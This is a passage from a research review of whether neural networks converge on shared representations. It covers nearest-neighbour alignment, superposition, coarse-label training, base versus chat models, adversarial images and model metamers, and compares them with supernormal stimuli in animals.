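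Two models can share fewer nearest neighbours when the gallery is larger, even if their arrangements are just as similar. Suppose one model arranges items along a line a kilometre long, and another uses the same arrangement but moves each item at random by up to 10 metres. With 100 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie within about 50 metres, and most of them are the same in both models. With 100,000 items, they lie within about 5 centimetres, and almost none are the same, because the random shifts are much larger than the distances between neighbours.

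Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this effect of scale. They also conjecture that as the gallery keeps growing, agreement on a fixed number of neighbours falls to zero if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. For example, an image model might separate photographs of one car from several angles, while a text model places their nearly identical captions close together. This would explain why models with the same kind of input keep agreeing while image and text models don't.

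The two teams disagree more about what "local" means than about the measurements. Gröger and colleagues have good evidence that models share neighbours for reasons other than their size. But Koepke and colleagues have the better case about "local", because the nearest 1 per cent of a varied collection of Wikipedia pictures is a broad group, and Gröger and colleagues didn't test finer ones.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. For each model, it links all the items into the single tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This overlap also grows with the models' capacity, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. But this kind of tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the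 shared ones. The tree score is therefore largely another measure of shared nearest neighbours.

### Newer language models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend held for later models. They fitted a line relating benchmark score to alignment with DINOv2 for the 19 language models from the 2024 study, then applied it to 36 further models, the newest from 2025. On two benchmarks closely related to next-word prediction, the line explained some of the variation in the further models' alignment ($R^2$ of 0.30 and 0.49). On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, it predicted their alignment worse than their own average would have ($R^2$ from −0.58 to −1.75), because the alignment had levelled off.

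Fine-tuning after the next-word stage doesn't explain this, because newer models without it also departed from the trend. Part of the explanation may be that the team used four sizes of DINOv2 but no newer vision models, since keeping the vision models fixed can limit how far alignment rises. A language model can also get better at arithmetic without learning anything more about what photographs show. The result is evidence against a simple rule that more capable language models align better with vision models, but a fuller test would improve the language and vision models together.

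### Categories and individual photographs

To find out what image and text models do agree on, the team used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, with captions written by a Gemini model. They reduced each model's activity to its three largest directions of variation and compared the models with RSA. The image and text models scored 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered this to 0.55, while pairs of models with the same kind of input lost at most 0.02. Since models with the same kind of input agree on the smaller directions, those directions are not just noise.

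Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but order the items within them differently. Relative to the agreement between two vision models, however, their image-text agreement was about as high within categories as between them. When the team averaged each category into a single point, image-text agreement was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Within categories, it was 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision models.

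Agreement was weakest, at 51 to 58 per cent of the vision level, on the full ordering of individual photographs, where nearly all the pairs come from different categories. The models may all place dogs closer to wolves than to sledges, yet differ on whether a particular husky in the snow is closer to a particular wolf or a particular sledge. The evidence for a coarse-fine split is good, but the split doesn't match category boundaries exactly.

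Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues think this is because the models organise the same details differently, not because the captions leave details out. However, they averaged each language model's activity over the whole caption, so a detail mentioned once in 500 words may have had little effect on the result.

### Evidence for a common core

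Other work has found shared structure that size does not easily explain. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared vision networks with varied architectures and objectives, and found that the dimensions of activity that recurred across networks best matched scans of people's brains. Fewer than ten of a network's most widely shared dimensions preserved most of its similarity to the brain. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that image-text agreement peaks at three directions, and is evidence that networks have a small set of shared dimensions, though brain scans are too coarse to reveal much finer agreement.

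Text models share enough that one model's vectors can be translated into another's without matching examples. Ramidi and Scharp describe how Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 with vec2vec, a method that maps vectors from both models into a common space and out again. It needs neither the original texts nor access to the model that produced the vectors. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction, and the team could reconstruct some of the text from them. This is a much stronger similarity than a shared list of neighbours, but both models take text as input, and Koepke and colleagues also found close agreement between models with the same kind of input.

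Images can be matched to text on a small scale. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories of image to their names with up to 100 per cent accuracy, using only the similarities within each model. A classifier built this way labelled 51.1 per cent of images correctly, against 10 per cent by chance. Matching ten categories such as ships and frogs requires only coarse agreement between the models.

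Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of what the models share. They suppose that each item $X$ has a few attributes out of a long list, and that a model represents it as

$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta$$

Here $Z$ marks which attributes the item has and is the same for every model. The weights $M$ give the strength of each attribute in a particular model, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. $A$ assigns each attribute a direction of activity, and $\eta$ is noise. If the attributes' directions are nearly at right angles, the similarity of two items is roughly a sum over the attributes they share.

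Suppose the item is a red car in the rain. In one model, a shared "car" adds 3 to the similarity, "red" adds 2 and "rain" adds 1. In another, "car" still adds 3, but "red" adds 1 and "rain" adds 2.

| Compared with | Shared attributes | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car in the sun | car, red | 5 | 4 |
| Blue car in the rain | car, rain | 4 | 5 |
| Street in the rain | rain | 1 | 2 |

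Both models place the two cars above the street, but they disagree about which car is nearest. So models could share all their attributes and still agree only coarsely.

Bangachev and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders. For most pairs of models, especially those pairing an image model with a text model, the autoencoder features produced more shared neighbours than the original activity did. Subtracting each model's average activity increased agreement for every pair. These results support the account, but the largest models had only four billion parameters. The team also discarded very common and very rare features, which may have removed some of the disagreement.

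### What models with the same data can test

Image and text models agree on a few large directions of variation and on broad groups, roughly the nearest 1 per cent of items in a varied collection. Networks that take the same kind of input agree in much finer detail. Neither finding shows whether the agreement comes from the world or from the data.

Bangachev and colleagues found that text models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. Sampling error shrinks at the same rate as a sample grows, so agreement seems to depend on how many examples the models have seen. This is consistent with models converging on whatever their training text contains, whether or not that text is a representative sample of the world.

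Comparing models trained on the same data can provide evidence against the claim that the world fixes their concepts, but it can't confirm the claim. Any differences between the models must come from something other than the data, such as architecture, objective or starting weights. But similarities may come from a quirk of the shared data, such as a photographer's habit of not taking pictures of empty parks.

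## What changes in a network when its objective or data change

Researchers can find out what a network's objective and data each contribute by changing one and keeping everything else the same. For very simple networks, they can calculate the outcome in advance.

### How fast a network learns a distinction

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the full course of learning for two-layer linear networks. Braun and colleagues later used the same kind of network to show that one function can have many internal arrangements. The network receives an item and learns to output its properties. In the paper's example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims,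 the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

A standard method from linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, breaks this table of items and properties into independent patterns. One pattern covers what all four items share, another separates animals from plants, and two more separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. Each pattern has a singular value $s$, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. Here $s$ is 2.65 for the shared pattern, 1.73 for animals versus plants, and 1 for each of the finer distinctions. If the weights start out small and random and the inputs are uncorrelated, the strength $a(t)$ of a pattern in the network grows as

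$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. With $a_0=0.001$ and $\tau=1$, the network learns the two kinds of distinction at very different times.

| Time | Animal or plant ($s=1.73$) | Canary or salmon ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% learned | 1% learned |
| 2 | 37% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

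The order in which the network learns distinctions depends on its depth as well as its data, because a network with only one layer of weights would learn them all at the same rate. Changing the data can reverse the order. If the canary and the salmon each had five properties of their own, the singular value for telling them apart would rise to 2.24, while the value for separating animals from plants would be 2.04. The network would then learn to tell the canary from the salmon before it separated animals from plants.

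Partway through training, the network also makes errors that appear in none of its training examples. In the table, its score for "the salmon can fly" (where 1 means yes) is 0.34 at time 3 and 0.02 by time 5. At time 3 the network already treats the salmon as an animal, and half of the animals in its data fly. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones.

Some categories never become learnable, however long training lasts. Suppose $K_o$ items share $K_f$ features, in a world of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features. Each of the shared features occurs with probability $p$ in the category's items, and features otherwise occur with probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define the category's *coherence* as

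$$C=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}$$

and show that the network learns the category only if $C$ is above 1. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.2, the first fraction equals 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. If we double the numbers of items and features in the world by adding unrelated ones, the coherence falls to 0.63 and the network misses the category, although nothing about the category itself has changed.

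These results are exact only for linear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to networks with ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, by analysing them through linear modules.

### Whether a feature gets its own direction

A nonlinear network can store more features than it has units, though it occasionally confuses them. The theory of linear networks leaves out this option, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls *superposition*. The paper's toy network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers, $h=Wx$, and then estimates the original list as $x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$. The training loss weights each feature's squared error by an importance that the researchers choose.

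In the smallest case, a network must represent two features, "fly" and "heron", with a single number. Each feature is present with probability $p$ and, when present, has a strength between 0 and 1. Errors about flies have importance 1 and errors about herons have importance $I$. The network can use the number for flies alone, for herons alone, or for both, with positive values representing flies and negative values representing herons.

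If herons and flies share the number, the network makes no errors when only one of them is present. When both are present, they partly cancel, and each estimate is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of that error averages 1/6, so the expected penalty for sharing is $(1+I)p^2/6$. If the network ignores herons instead, its best estimate is always their average strength, which gives an expected penalty of $I(p/3-p^2/4)$. Ignoring flies gives an expected penalty of $p/3-p^2/4$.

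| Importance of herons | Chance that each is present | Ignore herons | Ignore flies | Share | Best outcome for "heron" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.110 | 0.090 | dropped |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.0025 | shares a direction |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.330 | 0.110 | 0.240 | has its own direction |

When herons have importance 0.5, the best choice switches abruptly at $p = 0.44$, from sharing the number below that value to dropping herons above it. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries in trained networks. They also trained networks with two hidden units on five features of unequal importance. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in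 opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the toy model, the objective therefore determines each feature's importance, and the data determine how often features occur together. If only herons become rare, the penalties for sharing and for ignoring herons shrink together, so the choice between the two depends mostly on how common flies are. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies features that differ in frequency and describes a regime in which the network sacrifices some of them.

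The sharp boundaries depend partly on the architecture. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) split the toy network into several "experts", and the sharp boundaries disappeared as the number of experts grew. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks. Real training also doesn't provide a list of features and their importances, so nobody can yet use the formula to predict which features a language model will drop.

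### What frequency and symmetry in text predict

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often examples of about two dozen factual relations, such as countries and their largest cities, occur in a language model's training text. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map that turns the model's activity for a subject, such as "France", into its activity for the answer, "Paris". They tested the map by using it to edit the activity for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer.

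The success of these edits correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subject and answer had appeared together in training. Success correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training.

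A model can also know facts without representing them in this simple form. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but edits worked for only 44 per cent. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text. Merullo and colleagues did not alter any training text, so common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways that matter. Still, the link was strong enough that they could use measurements of the linear maps to estimate how often an answer had appeared in the training text. About 70 per cent of these estimates were within a factor of ten.

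Frequency helps predict whether a simple representation forms, and patterns in how often words appear together can predict its shape. Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both shapes from the same property of text. How often two months appear together, for example, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year.

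Seasons provide a smaller example. A word-embedding model, which learns one vector per word from co-occurrence alone, makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximate their pointwise mutual information, as in the derivation by Huh and colleagues. Suppose this is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors fit exactly:

| Season | Vector |
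|---|---|
| Winter | (1, 0, 1) |
| Spring | (0, 1, 1) |
| Summer | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (0, −1, 1) |

The last entry is the same for every season, and the first two space the seasons equally around a circle. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

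They also changed the data by deleting every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order (the team left out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so each month's position can be recovered from how often it appears with such words. A few strongly seasonal words were enough, while number words did not help. Deleting the text that states a relation directly may therefore do little to remove the representation of that relation.

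*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, including one that explains why language models place celestial objects on a sphere. In these cases the world and the data are hard to separate, because the actual seasons lead people to write about skiing in winter. But a model that read only Australian text would presumably learn the same circle with words in different places, such as "beach" near December instead of July.

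### The same photographs with fewer labels

The clearest experiment on objectives kept the images fixed and changed only the labels. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on the ImageNet photographs, some to sort them into the usual 1,000 categories and others into between 2 and 64 broad classes. Within each architecture, the training recipe stayed the same and only the output layer changed size.

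The researchers made the broad classes by finding the direction in which a pretrained network's activity varied most across all the images, then splitting the images at the median. Splitting them again along a second direction gave four classes, and a third gave eight. They then trained new networks from random weights to predict these classes. Using representational similarity analysis, they compared the new networks with brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques, and a model of human similarity judgements based on 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures.

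Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to high-level visual cortex in both species as the 1,000-class network. They matched human judgements clearly better than the 1,000-class network did, and on this measure a network trained on eight classes also beat every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images. Networks trained on broad classes with about 1 per cent of the photographs still matched human judgements better than a 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

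The choice of classes strongly affected how similar the networks were to high-level cortex. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by raw pixels, which mostly captures brightness and colour layout, the trained networks were less similar to it than an untrained network was. Training of any kind made little difference to similarity with early visual cortex, and in macaques the untrained network was the most similar.

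The broad classes may contain knowledge from the network that produced them. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits per image, but the eight groups came from CLIP, which learned from a huge number of human captions. Mehta and Bonner therefore tried labels that did not come from a vision network's activity. They classified each ImageNet category as natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, which gives eight classes. A language model drafted these labels from the category names, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A network trained on these labels matched the 1,000-class network in comparisons with human visual cortex and beat it in comparisons with human judgements, although it did slightly worse than the network trained on eight classes from CLIP.

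This control addresses the worry about pretrained networks, but Mehta and Bonner chose the three distinctions because neuroscientists already knew that they organise this part of the visual system. The results are weaker with classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Networks trained on those classes matched human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did once they had at least 10 classes, but matched cortex better only with 57. The result also weakens when researchers reweight the network's units to predict each part of the brain scans. Networks with eight classes then came close to the 1,000-class network, but it took 32 classes to match it. Training on eight well-chosen classes seems to make a network arrange images in a more human-like way, but the network may not necessarily represent more of what the brain represents.

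The results with handmade labels also challenge the idea that harder tasks make networks more brain-like. Sorting images into 1,000 categories is harder, by Cao and Yamins's definition, than sorting them into the eight handmade classes, because each category belongs to a single class. Yet training on the harder task gave no better match to cortex and a worse match to human judgements. This may be because similarity scores depend on variance. Training on broad classes makes differences between groups such as animals and vehicles large, and human judgements also emphasise these differences. The 1,000-class network may contain the same distinctions, but with less of its variance devoted to them. However, keeping only its largest directions of variation did not make it as human-like as a network trained on broad classes, so the two networks differ in more than the number of small details they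 represent.

### Objects in images

Other comparisons include self-supervised objectives as well as labels. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activity for pairs of image patches to test whether vision transformers represent which patches belong to the same object. The baseline accuracy, from always answering "different objects", was 72.6 per cent.

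| Model | Training objective | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | match altered views of one image | 90.2% |
| ViT-Large | predict human labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | match images to captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

The best and worst models in the table are both self-supervised, so the absence of labels can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that matching altered views of an image rewards features that stay the same when an object's appearance changes. Filling in a missing patch may reward texture and colour more. But these were ready-made models that also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

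DINOv2 seems to use the information. When the team took the part of the activity that the probe relied on and shuffled it among an image's patches, accuracy at labelling the image's regions fell from 44.1 to 39.2 per cent, and DINOv2's training error rose.

Describing the probe's target as "same object" may overstate what these models represent. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the signal fades with distance. On one set of photographs, a probe gave neighbouring patches of an object a 69 per cent chance of belonging together, but only 44 per cent for patches more than 15 patches apart. It also confused two objects of the same class more often than two objects of different classes, even at matched distances. "Nearby, or the same kind of thing" would describe much of this behaviour. Most pairs of patches from one object are close together, so a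 high average score doesn't distinguish the two descriptions. Singal found the same pattern in CLIP, while the signal in MAE was close to chance.

### Physics in video

A network can learn from video by predicting the missing pixels or by predicting its own representation of the missing part, as JEPAs do. With the second approach, the network can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with a test that psychologists use on infants. They showed each network a possible and an impossible version of the same scene and counted the network as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible version. In one impossible version, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears.

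V-JEPA, which predicts representations, picked the physically impossible video from a pair 98, 66 and 62 per cent of the time on three test sets. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. The two were trained on different videos, so the objective may not account for the whole gap. Measuring surprise by pixel error may also put VideoMAEv2 at a disadvantage. A missing ball changes only a small part of the picture, so the network could represent the ball's disappearance without its total error changing much.

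The better-controlled experiments changed one thing at a time within V-JEPA. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered accuracy on the first test by only about 5 points, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification. The kind of video mattered much more. Networks trained only on short clips of people handling objects stayed near chance, while those trained on tutorials did best. The amount of video made little difference. A network trained on 128 hours of tutorials, replayed many times, still reached over 70 per cent accuracy.

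Even the networks trained on tutorials did no better than untrained ones at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects that passed through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are too rare in the videos, or that a learner has to handle objects to understand how they interact. The first explanation would be easy to test by adding videos of collisions and keeping the objective the same.

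### Similarity that depends on the test images

The objective can also affect how well the similarity between two models on one set of images predicts their similarity on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured the similarity of every pair among 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. They checked whether the pairs most alike on one set were also most alike on another. Similarity was most consistent across sets for self-supervised models and less consistent for models trained on labels or captions, while architecture and size seemed to matter little.

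This may be because labels constrain a network mainly on the distinctions they name. Two networks trained to tell dog breeds apart might represent dogs similarly but satellite pictures differently. The highest similarities were among models trained on images and text, so the finding doesn't mean that self-supervised models resemble one another most. Ciernik and colleagues warn that objective, architecture and data tend to vary together in published models, so the finding is weaker evidence about objectives than the coarse-label experiment.

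### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further on conversations and ratings of its replies, which produces a *chat model*. The further training changes both the data and the objective, but it starts from a network that already represents many concepts. It could add new concepts or change how the model uses the existing ones.

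In 2025 Minder, Dumas and colleagues used a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder learns one list of features and gives each feature a direction in each model. A feature with a direction only in the chat model looks like a concept that the further training added, and earlier work had found many such features.

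Minder and colleagues showed that many of the features that crosscoders had identified as chat-specific were artefacts. The usual crosscoder is penalised for every direction it uses, so it may drop a feature's direction in the base model even though the feature is present there. It may also split one shared concept into two entries, one for each model. A crosscoder that kept only the strongest features for each batch of text largely avoided both errors. The chat-specific features that remained included ones for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal. Many were active on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which a base model has little need to interpret.

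Other comparisons also suggest that most concepts carry over. In 2024 Kissane and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also worked on its chat version. That year, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. Versions with further training did this better but used essentially the same components as the base model. Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that the direction for truth was very similar before and after further training, while the direction for refusal changed.

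None of these methods can fully settle whether a chat-specific feature is a new concept. The chat model may compute "this question is about me" from distinctions the base model already had, such as who is speaking and whom a question addresses. A crosscoder trained on one layer would still identify the combination as new.

The learning equation for linear networks suggests why reuse of existing concepts might be common. A distinction with a singular value of 1 is half learned at time 3.5 if its starting strength is 0.001, but at time 1.1 if it is 0.1. If large networks behave similarly, a short period of further training will mostly strengthen distinctions that are already partly present. A concept the base model lacks would need longer training or much stronger support in the new data.

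## Whether shared concepts hold outside the conditions that formed them

An old distinction helps a learner in new conditions only if it still picks out the right things, and in animals it often doesn't. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen gave nesting birds dummy eggs and found that many preferred the dummies to their own. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples tried to sit on a bright blue, black-dotted dummy so large that they kept sliding off. Herring gull chicks, which get food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of the parent's head. Tinbergen called these objects *supernormal stimuli* because they produce a stronger response than the natural object does.

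### Eggs and beer bottles

Tinbergen's student Gerard Baerends made about 200 fake eggs, including square and giant ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony to find out which features of an egg matter to gulls. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared about shape and size but hardly at all about spots or colour.

In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small glass bumps, somewhat like the female's wing cases. The two biologists put four bottles on open ground, and two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. One male held on while ants bit him, and KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that six males mounted the bottles and none left until the researchers moved them.

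These cues had worked well in the niche. Suppose a gull's eggs are between 6 and 8 centimetres long, and longer ones hatch more often. The rules "choose the longer egg" and "choose the egg closest to 8 centimetres" lead to the same choice in every natural nest. They differ only when someone adds a 20-centimetre dummy, so natural selection would not have favoured the safer rule. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes a similar preference in fish that live in empty snail shells. Many preferred the most exaggerated of the printed shells on offer. Such preferences may evolve when choosing a slightly exaggerated object is beneficial and extremely exaggerated ones are too rare to do much harm.

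Exaggerated signals don't fool every animal. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls like a whole brood, and the warblers bring more food. But when researchers played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, the parents did not feed their chicks more often, and the males fed them less (*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*). To predict which objects will fool an animal, biologists need to know which cue it uses, and its behaviour in the wild may not reveal the cue.

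### Images that fool a network

An *adversarial image* is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although to people it looks the same as before. A classifier that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values shows how this is possible. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the best attack raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. The score then changes by

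$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who shifts each value by 8/255 of the full brightness range, a common limit in tests, can change the score by 9.6 by choosing the direction of each shift to match the sign of its weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.17. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests on noisy images and still fail on an image designed to fool it. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output near a given image and improve the attack step by step.

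Adversarial images show that a network's concept of a dog depends on faint patterns that people don't use. These patterns may well accompany dogs in ordinary photographs, in which case training would reward the network for using them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, note that attacks designed for one network often fool others but don't fool people to a similar degree. So networks can agree with one another because they share a cue that people don't use.

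Adversarial attacks leave the original distinction intact in part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained probes on each layer of a 152-layer classifier. When an attack made the final layer misclassify an image, the probes still identified the correct class in most of the earlier layers and found the wrong class only in the last few.

### Images that only the network recognises

An adversarial image looks unchanged to people but changes a network's response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the reverse case in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of perception, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that look or sound the same. A mixture of red and green light, for instance, can look identical to pure yellow light. A *model metamer* is an input that produces nearly the same activity in a network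 as a natural image or sound.

To make a metamer of a photograph, researchers recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to the photograph. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activity at that layer. All later layers then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label. People viewed the metamers and chose one of 16 categories for each.

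The team made metamers for ten standard vision networks. People recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy fell almost to chance for metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from networks that recognise spoken words also sounded like noise. Self-supervised networks had the same problem, so human labels can't be the cause. Training networks on images that made them rely less on texture didn't help.

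A network's category "dog" includes images that no person would call a dog. Training does little to exclude them, because such images don't occur in the training data. This fault is different from vulnerability to adversarial images. Feather and colleagues compared two networks that resisted adversarial images about equally well, using metamers, which are images generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image. People recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's.

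Most networks also failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of other standard networks. The metamers they did recognise tended to be recognisable to people too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, as we would expect if its architecture and training history determine part of what it represents. Comparisons on natural images can fail to reveal this. At the time of testing, three of the networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual cortex.

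People might also have private metamers, but nobody can compute them without detailed access to a person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and architecture made networks' metamers more recognisable, so recognition doesn't require such peculiarities. That is a good reason to try to reduce them in networks, but it doesn't show that people have none.

*Adversarial training*, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, was one change that made metamers more recognisable. Adding random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images after adversarial training.

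### Training on several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to remove the mismatch by making a network's input more like a person's. People see an object from different distances and while their eyes move, but a classifier usually gets one sharp, still image. The two researchers gave their classifier four copies of each image at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and added noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They also combined predictions from several layers so that no single layer dominated.

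The researchers' best classifiers without adversarial training kept an accuracy of about 72 per cent on a ten-category test and 48 per cent on a 100-category test under a standard set of attacks. When the researchers searched for changes that would turn one class into another, the resulting images often made sense to people, such as a cloud that became a mountain. They proposed that a network whose adversarial images usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

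Tests with stronger attacks contradicted this. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the published code and tested it on 100 images from each collection.

| | Ten categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Stronger attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

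The standard attacks had failed because the classifier's random changes and its way of combining layers hid which pixels to alter. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random versions of each image and designed their attacks on a copy of the classifier that combined the layers by simple averaging. Those attacks also worked on the original classifier. A bug, which Fort found, had exaggerated the effect in the first version of their report, but these figures come from the corrected version.

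Some, but not all, of the successful attacks still looked meaningful, including one that turned a cat into a dog. So the classifier learned some cues that people share, which makes it useful for generating and editing images, but it also kept many that people don't share. The meaningful changes were just easier to find. This weakens the argument in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* that the right architecture had produced a human-like concept of a mountain.

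### Training on human judgements

Another approach is to train a network directly on how people group things. Most people who are shown a fox, a cat and a starfish pick the starfish as the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that many vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

The millions of available human odd-one-out choices cover only a few thousand images, so large models trained directly on them would overfit. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small linear adapter on top of one vision model until its similarities approximated human choices. They used this adapted model as a teacher, generating odd-one-out choices for a much larger collection of photographs and training other models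 to match them.

They tested the results on new judgements from 473 people. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Images to choose from | Before | After | One person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |

On questions about very different categories, the weakest model did barely better than guessing before training. After training, every model agreed with the majority of people more often than a typical person did, which is possible because a majority vote removes individual quirks. The models also became less certain on the questions that took people longer. Within categories, the gains were smaller and no model reached the human level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that handles text and images, did clearly worse than the retrained models, so access to language doesn't seem to be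 enough to produce the same improvement.

The retraining also helped with tasks it did not target. When models had to learn a category from one labelled example, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human-like grouping helps a model's categories work in a wider range of conditions. But these tests all use natural photographs, so they don't show whether the retrained models have more recognisable metamers or resist deliberate attacks. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that their method does not account for context or cultural differences, and that it can't copy human judgement without also copying its flaws.

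### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

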